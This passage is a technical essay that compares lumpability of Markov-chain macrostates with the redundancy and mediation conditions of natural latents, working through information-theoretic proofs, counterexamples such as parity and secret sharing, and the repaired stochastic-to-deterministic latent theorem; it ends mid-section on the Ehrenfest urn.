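# Whether lumpable macrostates satisfy the redundancy and mediation conditions of natural latents

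## Background: lumpable macrostates and natural latents

A macrostate is a coarse description of a system, such as the temperature of a gas instead of the position and velocity of every molecule, or the number of upward-pointing spins in a magnet instead of the direction of each spin. Any function of the detailed state defines a macrostate, but almost all of these functions are useless. Two separate fields have developed tests for the useful ones. In the theory of Markov chains, a macrostate is lumpable when its present value predicts its next value as well as the full detailed state would. In recent work on how different minds come to share concepts, a variable is a natural latent when an observer could determine it from any one of several parts of a system and it accounts for everything those parts have in common.

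Lumpability and being a natural latent are different properties, although the temperature of a gas seems to have both. A macrostate's present value can predict its future perfectly even if it can't be determined from any single part of the system. Parts can also share a variable whose present value predicts its future poorly. How far one property implies the other depends on what counts as a part, especially on whether the parts are regions of space or moments in time.

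### Markov chains, blocks and bits

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends on its present state but not on earlier ones. In snakes and ladders, for example, a player's next square depends only on the present square and the throw. The microstate X_t is the full state at time t. It has parts X_t^1, ..., X_t^n, such as the spins of a magnet or the contents of the regions of a box. A function f assigns each microstate to exactly one block, so the blocks form a partition of the microstates. The macrostate Z_t = f(X_t) is the label of the block that contains X_t.

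The entropy H(Z) measures uncertainty about Z in bits. It is the average of −log2 p over the values of Z, weighted by their probabilities p, so a fair coin has 1 bit and a fair die has about 2.58. The conditional entropy H(Z | W) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains after one learns W. For example, a fair die still has about 1.58 bits after one learns whether the face is odd. The mutual information I(Z; W) = H(Z) − H(Z | W) is the reduction in uncertainty, which is exactly 1 bit in the die example.

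Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | W), is the information that X and Y share given W. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given W. For example, the readings of two thermometers in the same room share a lot of information, but almost none given the room's true temperature. Conditioning can also increase shared information. Two independent fair coin tosses share none, but given whether they match, each toss determines the other, so they share 1 bit. Conditioning on a badly chosen macrostate can likewise increase the information that the parts of a system share.

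### Lumpability

Merging states usually destroys the Markov property. Microstates in the same block can differ in ways that affect the next step, and earlier block labels may carry information about those differences, so they can help predict the next label even when the current one is known. John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell, whose textbook *Finite Markov Chains* appeared in 1960, coined the term lumpability for the cases in which the merged process is still Markov.

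A chain is strongly lumpable, for a given partition, when every microstate in a block has the same total probability of moving into each block. Z is then a Markov chain from any starting distribution, always with the same transition probabilities. Take four states, with block A = {1, 2} and block B = {3, 4}:

| Present state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | total to A | total to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
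| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

States 1 and 2 have different transition probabilities to individual states, but both stay in A with probability 0.6. States 3 and 4 also have the same total probability of moving to each block. Once the current block is known, knowing the state within it doesn't help predict the sequence of future blocks.

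Weak lumpability requires only that Z be Markov for at least one starting distribution. For example, if we change row 1 of the table to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and row 2 to 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, state 1 stays in A with probability 0.8 and state 2 with probability 0.4, so strong lumpability fails. But if the chain starts with all four states equally likely, the two states of a block remain equally likely given any sequence of block labels, because the average of rows 1 and 2 is 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and the average of rows 3 and 4 is 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3. The macrostate then follows a Markov chain with the same probabilities as before, 0.6 and 0.4. If the chain starts in state 1 instead, the macrostate no longer follows that Markov chain, because the probability of remaining in A is 0.8 at the first step and 0.65 at the second.

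For an irreducible chain (one that can get from any state to any other), Kemeny and Snell proved that if some starting distribution makes the lumped process Markov, the stationary distribution does too (theorem restated in Peng 1996). The stationary distribution is the one that the chain's dynamics leave unchanged. To test such a chain for weak lumpability, it is therefore enough to check the stationary distribution.

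The two properties come apart neatly in terms of information. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, proved that a stationary, irreducible and aperiodic finite chain is strongly lumpable exactly when H(Z_{t+1} | Z_t) = H(Z_{t+1} | X_t). (Their theorem covers macrostates with longer memory too; this is the one-step case.) Since X_t determines Z_t, the difference between the two sides is a conditional mutual information, and the criterion becomes

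I(X_t; Z_{t+1} | Z_t) = 0.

In words, once the present macrostate is known, the microstate adds no information about the next macrostate. The one-step case follows directly from the definition of lumpability. The added information is zero exactly when all microstates of positive probability within a block give the same distribution over the next block, and in a stationary irreducible chain every microstate has positive probability. The added information is 0 for the table above. For the altered table it is 0.062 bits under the uniform distribution, even though Z is still a Markov chain there. Under weak lumpability, the present macrostate predicts the next one as well as the full macrostate history does, but the microstate may predict it better.

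Some macrostates narrowly fail both tests. Geiger and Temmel give a four-state chain, again with blocks {1, 2} and {3, 4}, in which state 1 always stays in the first block, state 2 stays with probability 0.5, and states 3 and 4 each enter it with probability 0.25. When the chain is in the first block, the previous block alone fixes the odds between states 1 and 2. The chain is in state 1 with probability 0.6 if it was already in the first block and 0.8 if it has just arrived, so its chance of staying is 0.8 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Predicting the next block therefore requires the last two blocks, and once those are known, the microstate at the earlier of the two steps adds nothing.

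Two partitions are strongly lumpable for every chain. One puts all the microstates in a single block, so the macrostate never changes and is perfectly predictable. The other gives each microstate its own block, so the macrostate is Markov because it is the microstate. Lumpability alone is therefore not enough to make a macrostate good. It is also rare for partitions between these extremes. Geiger and Temmel cite a result of Gurvits and Ledoux that the lumpable chains form a nowhere dense set, so an arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities can destroy lumpability.

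### Mediation, redundancy and the theorem that joins them

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some observable parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables, which are unobserved quantities in their models. The idea of a natural latent comes from a question about translating between these models: when can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's latent is?

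A natural latent is a latent Λ over parts X^1, ..., X^n that satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. The parts may be regions of a system at one moment, or the system's whole microstate at several moments. In the second case, the lag k is the number of steps between two moments.

Mediation holds when the parts are independent given Λ. The standard example is repeated rolls of a die with an unknown bias. Earlier rolls help predict later ones only because they reveal the bias, so the rolls are independent given the bias. The mediation error e_med is the information the parts still share given Λ, which for two parts is I(X^1; X^2 | Λ).

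Redundancy holds when each part alone determines Λ. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of cutting a photograph of a bicycle into small patches, any one of which shows the bicycle's colour. The redundancy error e_red is the largest of the entropies H(Λ | X^i).

A natural latent has to meet both conditions over the same parts, since either is easy to meet alone. The part X^1 mediates between X^1 and X^2, because knowing X^1 leaves no uncertainty about it, and a constant is redundant over any parts. In Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example, the parts are well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium and the latent is the temperature. Any chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the molecular details of distant chunks are close to independent given the temperature.

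The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable, possibly invented by different people with different models in mind. Then

H(R | M) ≤ e_med + 2 e_red,

where e_med is the mediation error of M and e_red the redundancy error of R. The exact case takes one thought. Fix a value of M. Given that value, X^1 and X^2 are independent, and yet R is a function of X^1 and also a function of X^2, so two independent variables always agree. That can happen only if neither of them varies. Hence R is constant for each value of M, which makes it a function of M.

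Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with a calculus of diagrams. For two parts it also follows in two lines from the definitions:

H(R | M) ≤ I(R; X^1 | M) + H(R | X^1)

I(R; X^1 | M) ≤ I(X^2; X^1 | M) + H(R | X^2)

The first line splits the uncertainty about R into the part that X^1 would resolve and the part that would remain, which is at most H(R | X^1). The second line holds because the pair (R, X^2) shares at least as much information with X^1 as R does, and adding R to X^2 increases the shared information by at most H(R | X^2). Adding the two lines bounds the uncertainty about R by e_med plus one redundancy term for each part.

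The errors can be small in practice. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and toss it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The median of the first batch, which is the majority outcome, is nearly redundant because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The two-line proof gives a bound of 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median without error and so only one redundancy term contributes.

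Because a natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, the theorem implies that every other mediator determines it and that it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so there is at most one exact natural latent for a given choice of parts, up to relabelling.

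Translation follows because Bob's latent determines Alice's whenever Alice's is natural and Bob's mediates between the same two parts. No weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee this. Bob could use X^1 as his latent, since it mediates trivially, so Alice's latent must be a function of X^1. He could also use X^2, so her latent must be a function of X^2 too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. With three or more parts, the same argument gives a weaker condition, because Bob's trivial latent must then contain all the parts but one. *Minimal motivation of natural latents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, therefore derives weak redundancy, under which one can compute the latent when any single part is missing.

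The guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts, and if Bob's latent explains all the dependence between those parts. Even then, the theorem establishes only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents would still have to work out which of their words correspond to which latents.

### When an exact natural latent exists

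Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an exact natural latent over two parts exists if and only if the parts are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. If Λ is an exact natural latent, redundancy implies that there are functions f_1 and f_2 with f_1(X^1) = f_2(X^2) in every case that can occur. This equality is the deterministic constraint, and by mediation the parts are independent given the shared value. Conversely, if the parts are independent given the value of such a constraint, that value is itself a natural latent.

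A small example shows how strict these conditions are. Let X^1 consist of two coin tosses (S, A) and X^2 of two tosses (S, B). If A and B are independent of each other and of S, then S is a natural latent. Now suppose instead that B equals A with probability 0.9. S is still redundant, but it no longer mediates, because X^1 and X^2 have 0.53 bits of mutual information given S. No other variable satisfies both conditions either, since any mediator would have to carry information about one part that the other does not determine, which violates redundancy.

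We can find every redundant variable from a table with a row for each value of X^1 and a column for each value of X^2, in which the cells with positive probability are marked. A redundant variable is constant across the marked cells in each row, because X^1 determines it, and across those in each column, because X^2 does. It is therefore constant over any set of marked cells connected through shared rows and columns. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) uses this table and calls the connected sets blocks, which are different from the blocks of microstates in a lumping. The block label is the largest redundant variable, and it is an exact natural latent only if X^1 and X^2 are independent within each block.

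If every joint state has positive probability, the table has a single block, so any redundant variable must be a constant, which is the trivial latent. A constant mediates only if the parts are independent, so such a system has no natural latent when its parts are dependent. Many physical models meet this condition. For example, a finite magnet with finite energies has a positive probability of being in any arrangement of its spins at any temperature above zero.

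In information theory, the entropy of the largest redundant variable is called the Gács-Körner common information, and the least information that an exact mediator can carry about the parts is called the Wyner common information. The mutual information between the parts is at least the Gács-Körner value and at most the Wyner value. Yu and Tan (2022) show in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* that all three quantities are equal exactly when the largest redundant variable also mediates, that is, when an exact natural latent exists.

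Exact natural latents are thus even more fragile than exact lumpability. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 LessWrong post, illustrates this with a single fair bit. When X^2 is a perfect copy of X^1, the bit is a natural latent. If a fresh coin toss replaces the copy one time in a hundred, the mutual information between X^1 and X^2 is still 0.955 bits, but every joint state is now possible, and the entropy of the largest redundant variable drops from 1 bit to 0.

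For the noisy pair, X^1 itself mediates exactly when used as the latent, and X^2 leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. X^1 is therefore a very good natural latent under the approximate definitions, even though no latent satisfies the exact ones. This is why the sizes of the errors matter more than whether the exact conditions hold.

The errors are not free to vary independently. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a sequel to that post, derives an identity that holds for any latent over two parts and any distribution. When the latent is a macrostate Z, and so a function of the two parts together, the identity becomes

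H(Z | X^1) + H(Z | X^2) = H(Z) − I(X^1; X^2) + I(X^1; X^2 | Z).

The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors. The right side is the macrostate's entropy minus the mutual information of the parts, plus the mediation error. So a macrostate with more entropy than the mutual information of the parts cannot be redundant. If two halves of a system share 1 bit and the macrostate has 5 bits of entropy, the redundancy errors add up to at least 4 bits, however well the macrostate predicts its own future.

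Strong correlation does not always reduce the errors. For two Gaussian parts with correlation ρ, the post shows that an exact mediator must have a redundancy error of at least ½ log2(1 + ρ) bits for at least one of the parts. Here the redundancy error is the information that one part adds about the latent when the other is already known. The bound approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, and drops to zero only when the parts become identical. Reducing the redundancy error below this bound requires allowing some mediation error.

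### Two proposals for what makes a macrostate good

Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* made lumpability a proposal about macrostates in general, not just a convenience for shrinking models. They were troubled by an old dispute over whether thermodynamic macrostates are facts about the world or reflections of our ignorance. If entropy is only ignorance, they remark, an ice cube melts when somebody becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. But macrostates cannot be wholly objective either, since physicists successfully describe the same fluid with a few bulk quantities or with local densities at every point, and nothing in the fluid determines which description to use.

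In Shalizi and Moore's account, the observer chooses which quantities to watch, and this choice partitions the microstates. The dynamics determine whether the partition is Markov. If it is not, the observer has to refine it by adding variables until it is. Good macrostates are the Markov partitions reached this way, and there is a unique coarsest one for each initial choice of observables. The pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium already qualify, because knowing their past values would not improve a prediction made from their present ones.

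The definition needs the starting observables because, as Shalizi and Moore point out, one could otherwise lump all of phase space into a single macrostate and correctly predict that the system will stay in it. Requiring the partition to be at least as fine as the observables rules this out, and taking the coarsest such partition rules out the microstate whenever a simpler description would suffice. They compare the macrostate with the history of observations rather than with the microstate, so their Markov property is closer to weak lumpability than to strong lumpability.

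For Wentworth and Lorell, a good concept captures what separate parts of the world share. They prove translatability and also give two less formal reasons to expect different minds to converge on natural latents. A system that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel should tend to pass on the smallest mediator, and a system whose reasoning has to survive the loss of any one input should tend to track the largest redundant variable. Both are plausible, but neither has been proved for actual learners.

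The definition of a natural latent involves time only if the parts are taken at different moments. When all the parts are taken at the same moment, the natural latents depend only on the joint distribution at that moment. For example, the two four-state chains above both have a uniform stationary distribution, so they have the same natural latents at stationarity, however the four states are encoded as a pair of parts. But the partition into A and B is strongly lumpable in only one of them. So no condition on simultaneous parts alone can determine whether a macrostate is lumpable.

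The physicist Jess Riedel raised essentially this gap in a LessWrong comment on Wentworth's earlier posts. Riedel, who studies branches of the quantum wavefunction by looking for variables that many separate regions of space record redundantly, welcomed the posts' emphasis on redundancy. Riedel also agreed that Wentworth's examples, such as temperature, pressure and the momentum of a centre of mass, are important because of local conservation, where a conserved quantity is a function of the microstate whose value does not change over time. But physicists often regard the predictability of these variables as their most important feature in practice, and Riedel, who had read only part of the posts, had not found it discussed there. Most variables depend on so many others that they have no usable equations of motion of their own. Hydrodynamic variables have closed equations of motion, which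 may be deterministic or random but are at least Markovian, and the remaining degrees of freedom are so close to random that nobody needs to simulate them.

One person who replied had independently come across a similar idea, which they thought was somewhat different from Wentworth's but guessed was connected to it. They recalled Wentworth saying that he was deliberately not using the predictability definition, but said this might be a misunderstanding. In another reply, someone wrote that Riedel's closed equations sounded very much like Shalizi and Moore's Markovian partitions, and quoted their abstract. Nobody in the exchange worked out when a variable with one of the properties must have the other.

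## What counts as a part, and how much redundancy is required

We can't determine whether a lumpable macrostate must be a natural latent until we choose the system's parts. We can check lumpability using only a chain's transition probabilities and a grouping of its microstates into blocks, but a natural latent is defined for a joint distribution over chosen parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, but their proofs don't require this.

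### Parts in space and parts in time

Two ways of dividing a Markov chain into parts matter here. In the spatial division, the parts are the regions X_t^1, ..., X_t^n at one moment, and their joint distribution is usually taken to be the stationary one. In the temporal division, the parts are the whole microstates X_t and X_{t+k}. Their joint distribution is the probability of the first state times the probability of moving from it to the second in k steps, so it depends directly on the dynamics. The candidate latent is Z_t in both divisions. Since X_t determines Z_t, redundancy in the temporal division depends only on whether X_{t+k} still reveals Z_t.

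The two readings can give opposite answers for the same macrostate, as a toy chain with a left bit and a right bit shows. The left bit starts as a fair coin toss and never changes, while the right bit is a fresh toss at every step. The left bit is a strongly lumpable macrostate. If the parts are the microstates at two different times, it is an exact natural latent, because both microstates contain it and they are independent given its value. If the parts are the two bits at a single time, it fails the redundancy condition by a full bit, because the right bit gives no information about it.

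In the second chain, a single fresh toss sets both bits to the same value at every step. The shared value is also strongly lumpable, since the present state doesn't affect the next toss. Unlike in the first chain, the value is an exact natural latent over the two bits, but a later microstate gives no information about it. Strong lumpability therefore doesn't guarantee redundancy under either reading.

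Whether a macrostate is a natural latent can also depend on the starting distribution. If the left bit of the first chain starts at 0 with probability 1, it is a constant and therefore redundant in space too. Strong lumpability, by contrast, holds for every starting distribution.

### Three flips or two batches of 500

The spatial reading still requires a choice of region size. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped three times and each flip counts as a part. The bias mediates between the flips, but no single flip comes close to revealing it. No other latent satisfies both conditions exactly either, because all eight sequences are possible and the flips are dependent.

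If we flip the same coin 1,000 times and take the first 500 flips and the last 500 as the two parts, the bias still mediates between them, and either part gives a good estimate of it. The bias is now usually considered an approximate natural latent, although neither the coin nor its bias has changed.

The error in the approximation is the information about the bias that the other parts add once one part is known. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, one of the three flips gives 0.28 bits and the other two add 0.35. A batch of 500 flips gives about 3.9 bits, and the second batch adds about 0.5. So grouping greatly raises the share of the available information that each part carries, but it doesn't reduce the error in bits. As the batches get longer, the second batch's contribution tends to half a bit, because doubling the number of flips halves the variance of the estimate.

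That half bit concerns the fine digits of the bias, and rounding removes most of it. The crudest rounding records only whether more than half of the 1,000 flips were heads. Seeing one flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about this majority outcome, seeing 500 leaves about 0.04, and seeing 999 leaves 0.001. But rounding this crudely weakens mediation, since the two batches still share about 2.5 bits given the majority outcome. Finer rounding reduces this shared information but increases the redundancy error.

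The opposite mistake is to keep too much detail. If each flip is its own part, the exact number of heads fails both conditions. It fails mediation because anyone who knows the count and 999 of the flips can work out the remaining one, so the flips aren't independent given the count. It fails redundancy because those 999 flips alone leave about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the count. Many natural macrostates are exact counts or sums, and they have the same problem unless they are rounded.

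Wentworth tentatively assumes that physics determines most of the choice of parts. Causes act locally, which suggests dividing the world into small volumes of spacetime, and he expects many different choices of well-separated chunks in a physical system to give nearly the same latent. This is plausible for the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, but the definition of a natural latent doesn't guarantee it.

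### Strong, weak and stochastic redundancy

The theorem that a mediator determines every redundant variable uses strong redundancy, which requires H(Λ | X^i) to be small for every part X^i. Weak redundancy requires only that the uncertainty in Λ be small given all the parts except X^i, for every i. Conditioning on more parts can't increase uncertainty, so strong redundancy implies weak redundancy. With the 1,000 flips as separate parts, the majority outcome has a strong redundancy error of 0.81 bits and a weak redundancy error of 0.001 bits. With only two parts, as in the temporal reading with two moments, the two conditions are the same because leaving one part out leaves just the other.

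If a discrete latent has a low conditional entropy given a part, then some function of that part equals the latent with high probability. A footnote to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves this implication open. If the entropy is ε bits, the best guess of the latent from the part is wrong with probability at most ε/2, so an error of 0.1 bits means at most one wrong guess in twenty.

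Exact weak redundancy is nearly as strict as exact strong redundancy. Suppose every combination of the parts' states has positive probability, as in a finite magnet above zero temperature. If we can leave out any one part and the rest still determine the macrostate, changing a single part never changes the macrostate. But we can turn any microstate into any other by changing one part at a time, so the macrostate must be constant. For such systems, only approximate weak redundancy allows a macrostate that varies.

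Stochastic redundancy requires the parts to carry the same information about the latent, but no part has to determine it. For two parts, I(Λ; X^2 | X^1) and I(Λ; X^1 | X^2) must both be small. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a post by Wentworth and Lorell, gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Once you have seen the mirror, checking your skin gives you almost no more information about the temperature, yet you still don't know what the temperature is. Another reader noted that this works only if the mirror and your skin change at about the same temperature. The half bit in the coin example is an error in this stochastic condition. The exact bias could never meet the deterministic condition, since no finite batch of flips determines all the digits of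 a real number.

For macrostates the stochastic version offers no relief. When the two parts together determine Z,

I(Z; X^2 | X^1) = H(Z | X^1) − H(Z | X^1, X^2) = H(Z | X^1),

which is the strong redundancy error again. The parts always determine Z_t in the temporal reading, and they do in the spatial reading whenever the two regions make up the whole system. A lumpable macrostate that fails one test then fails the other by exactly the same amount.

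### The resampling proof, its gap and the repair

The stochastic version still matters, because a natural latent doesn't have to be a function of the microstate. If the best latents were usually noisy, a search limited to macrostates would miss them. In the exact case, whenever a noisy natural latent exists, the largest redundant variable is also a natural latent and is a function of the parts, so searching macrostates is enough. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something similar holds in the approximate case, and in April 2025 they offered a bounty for a proof.

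They announced their own proof that August. It relied on a lemma from another of their posts, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). Resampling a latent means drawing a new value from its probability distribution given X^2 alone. Once X^2 is known, X^1 then adds nothing about the new latent. According to the lemma, the error in the other direction, which is how much X^2 adds once X^1 is known, could be at most nine times the original error.

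The argument for the lemma first diluted the latent by replacing it with a blank most of the time, which shrinks all the errors by the same factor. Once the errors were tiny, it replaced the usual measure of error, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with a squared Euclidean distance. Three steps of equal length cover at most three times that length, and squaring gives the factor of nine.

While trying to improve the bound, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found that the replacement is invalid. It works only when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one, and dilution doesn't change the ratio. For example, dilution might shrink probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.0002 and 0.0001, but the first would still be twice the second. Harwood and Gillen produced a distribution in which the error grew more than tenfold, and later one in which it grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell estimated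 a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

The lemma was false, but the conjecture might still have been true. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that two simple latents are always available: a constant, whose only error is I(X^1; X^2), and a copy of X^1, whose only error is H(X^1 | X^2). *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Harwood and Gillen, 2026) describes a numerical search for cases in which noisy latents do much better than deterministic ones. In the most extreme case found, the best deterministic latent's total error was about 1.82 times that of the best noisy latent.

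They hoped to finish the proof by showing that no noisy latent can do much better than a constant or a copy. A commenter gave a counterexample with two strings of 2k random bits each, which share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, but a constant has an error of k bits, as does a copy of either string.

Lorell (2026) published the repair on 11 August 2026 in *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It proves that for any two finite parts, some function of the parts has a total error (the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors) at most 1,771 times that of any noisy latent. Lorell had spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and declined to give a prose version. A reader who had independently formalised the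 conjecture then used Lorell's files to prove their own formalisation.

Others soon reduced C to 698 and then to 96. One of them also proved in Lean that C can't be lower than 1.948, so the earlier numerical searches had missed the worst cases. Another Lean proof covers any number of parts and every strength of redundancy from weak to strong, with a constant that depends on the number of parts.

This makes it reasonable to look for natural latents among macrostates, but the guarantee is still loose. If a noisy latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, C = 96 guarantees a macrostate with an error of at most 0.96 bits. A constant also meets that bound if the parts share less than 0.96 bits of information. If the true value of C is about 2, as the numerical evidence suggests, the bound falls to 0.02 bits.

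The theorem also bounds only the total error. Suppose the parts are a fair bit and a copy that is wrong one time in 200, and the latent reveals the first bit one time in ten and is otherwise blank. The latent's redundancy errors add up to 0.0045 bits, but a macrostate that mediates at least as well must have redundancy errors of at least 0.045 bits, ten times as much. Making the latent blank more often raises this ratio without limit. This family of examples, from a commenter on Lorell's post, rules out any version of the theorem that holds the mediation error fixed and bounds redundancy alone.

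### No single atom shows that something is a dog

A reader of Wentworth's posts raised a more basic objection, arguing that many useful concepts depend on how parts combine. The state of any one atom in a dog is equally consistent with a cat or an elephant. A large enough piece of the animal, or its DNA, would identify it as a dog, but the reader described a precisely built nanomachine for which even a large piece might not reveal its purpose. The position of one arm could fit either gathering resources or travelling fast, and only the whole arrangement would show which. Information that several parts carry jointly but none carries alone is called synergistic.

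Wentworth agreed that strong redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts, but added that weak redundancy is too weak, since one can lose far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. He suggested an intermediate condition, such as requiring that most random subsets containing 2% of the atoms reveal the latent. He thought the atoms' distribution given the latent might then have to factor into some simple form, with an error that shrinks as the percentage does.

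He also explained why the simple version of this fails. The XOR of some bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Suppose the latent is one bit and there are 1,000 parts. In every group of 20 parts, 19 get fresh random bits, and the last gets whichever bit makes the XOR of all 20 bits equal the latent. Any 20 parts can then recover the latent, while any 19 have no information about it. But each part belongs to about 7 × 10^39 groups and has to hold a bit for each, so Wentworth hoped that a reasonable limit on the size of the parts might make his suggestion work.

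Limiting the size of the parts isn't enough, because Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing scheme achieves the same thing with about 10 bits per part. The scheme hides the latent as the constant term of a random polynomial of degree 19, with arithmetic modulo the prime 1,009, and gives part i the polynomial's value at i. Twenty values determine the polynomial, but nineteen are equally compatible with every constant term.

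If only most groups of 20 parts have to recover the latent, one bit per part is enough. For example, each part can be the XOR of a random selection from ten random bits, one of which is the latent, as long as the latent is never selected by itself. No part alone carries any information about the latent, but 20 random parts recover it more than 99.9% of the time. The 1,000 parts are far from independent given the latent, since the other nine bits then determine all of them. Ruling out this example would require a different assumption, perhaps about which parts can influence each other.

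The versions of redundancy thus give very different verdicts on macrostates that depend on all the parts together. Here are three one-bit macrostates of 1,000 one-bit parts, with the uncertainty in bits that remains after seeing some of the parts:

| Macrostate | One part | 20 random parts | All but one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority outcome for a coin of unknown bias | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.001 |
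| Latent hidden by random XORs | 1 | below 0.001 | 0 |
| Parity of independent fair flips | 1 | 1 | 1 |

None of the three satisfies strong redundancy when each bit is a part. The hidden latent satisfies both weak redundancy and the 2% condition, even though it mediates badly. Parity, the XOR of all the bits, fails every version of the redundancy condition. Grouping the bits into batches helps the majority outcome satisfy redundancy but doesn't help parity, because a batch that lacks even one bit gives no information about the parity of the whole.

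In the temporal reading, each part is a complete microstate, so dependence on every micro-variable is no obstacle at the start. The reader who raised the objection also considered this solution, using the example of a three-dimensional video of a dog in which every frame shows that it is a dog. The reader found it unambitious because it doesn't explain how a concept arises from an arrangement of parts at one moment. The temporal reading also makes redundancy depend on the dynamics. A dog is still a dog in the next frame, but if somebody tosses a set of coins again between frames, their earlier parity is lost completely.

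## Lumpable macrostates that no part records

When the parts are regions of a system at one moment, strong lumpability does not limit either the redundancy error or the mediation error of a natural latent. Three counterexamples are a subsystem that never interacts with the rest, the parity of a set of coins, and the number of heads among them. Each follows from the definitions in a few lines, and similar examples have been published for all three.

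The parts are independent in all three, so I(X^1; X^2) = 0 and the identity for the errors of a macrostate shortens to

H(Z | X^1) + H(Z | X^2) = H(Z) + I(X^1; X^2 | Z).

The two redundancy errors therefore sum to at least the macrostate's entropy, and exceed it if conditioning on Z makes the parts dependent. When the parts are independent, only a constant can be redundant, however many lumpable macrostates the dynamics allow.

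### A subsystem that keeps to itself

Let the microstate be a pair (Y, W), where Y and W are Markov chains that start independently and never influence each other. The next value of Y depends only on its present value, so Y is strongly lumpable. But W carries no information about Y, so H(Y | W) = H(Y). If Y is the order of a pack of cards that somebody keeps shuffling and W is the weather, the redundancy error is about 226 bits. The earlier chain with a frozen left bit is the smallest case. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of pair in *Software in the natural world* to make the different point that even pure noise can count as a self-contained level.

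The mediation error is zero here, because Y and W are independent with or without conditioning. It is no longer zero if we add a third region by measuring the weather with two thermometers on the same wall. Their readings share a lot of information, and the order of the cards accounts for none of it. Y is still strongly lumpable, but it now fails both redundancy and mediation.

Requiring a macrostate to depend on every part doesn't guarantee redundancy. It would exclude this example, which is easy to dismiss because nobody would describe a pack of cards and the weather by the order of the cards alone. But parity depends on every part and still isn't redundant.

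### Parity

A system consists of n fair coins. At each step, one coin is chosen at random and turned over with probability 0.1. Turning over any coin changes the parity of the number of heads, so the parity changes with probability 0.1 from every microstate. The parity is therefore strongly lumpable. The current parity also predicts the next one fairly well, providing 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to determine it.

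At stationarity all 2^n arrangements are equally likely, so any group that lacks even one coin carries zero bits about the parity. Parity therefore fails every version of redundancy, as it did for independent flips.

The parity of the total also fails mediation. Given that parity, the parity of one half of the coins fixes the parity of the other, so the halves share exactly 1 bit, however many coins there are. For example, two independent tosses share 1 bit once we know whether they match. A constant would be a better latent, since it mediates between independent halves without error.

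*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme version. The system keeps its parity with a fixed probability and otherwise switches it, then picks a random arrangement with the resulting parity. Even the complete microstate gives no information about the next state of any one element, whereas each coin in the coin example predicts its own next state because it usually stays as it is. The system's parity still predicts its next parity.

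Rosas and colleagues regard this as a clear case of emergence. They call a macrostate causally emergent when it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries, and they prove that such a macrostate is never a function of one part alone. Exact redundancy requires a macrostate to be a function of each part alone, so no macrostate can be both causally emergent in their sense and exactly redundant.

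Whether parity is a natural latent depends on the system. *Software in the natural world* describes rule 150, a cellular automaton in which each cell on a ring takes the XOR of its own state and its two neighbours' states. Every old cell feeds into three new ones, so the parity never changes. On a ring of 1,000 cells, the rule permutes the microstates. If the cells start as independent fair coin tosses, they remain so, and no proper subset ever gives any information about the parity. On a ring of three cells, however, each cell becomes the XOR of all three after one step. Every cell then equals the parity, which is an exact natural latent. Parity is strongly lumpable on both rings, so lumpability alone doesn't determine whether it is a natural latent.

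### The number of heads

The number of heads, N, is harder to dismiss, because many physical macrostates are counts or sums. Suppose we have 1,000 fair coins, and at each step we choose one at random and toss it again. This is a version of the Ehrenfest urn, a model of gas molecules moving between two connected chambers, with heads representing a molecule in the left chamber.

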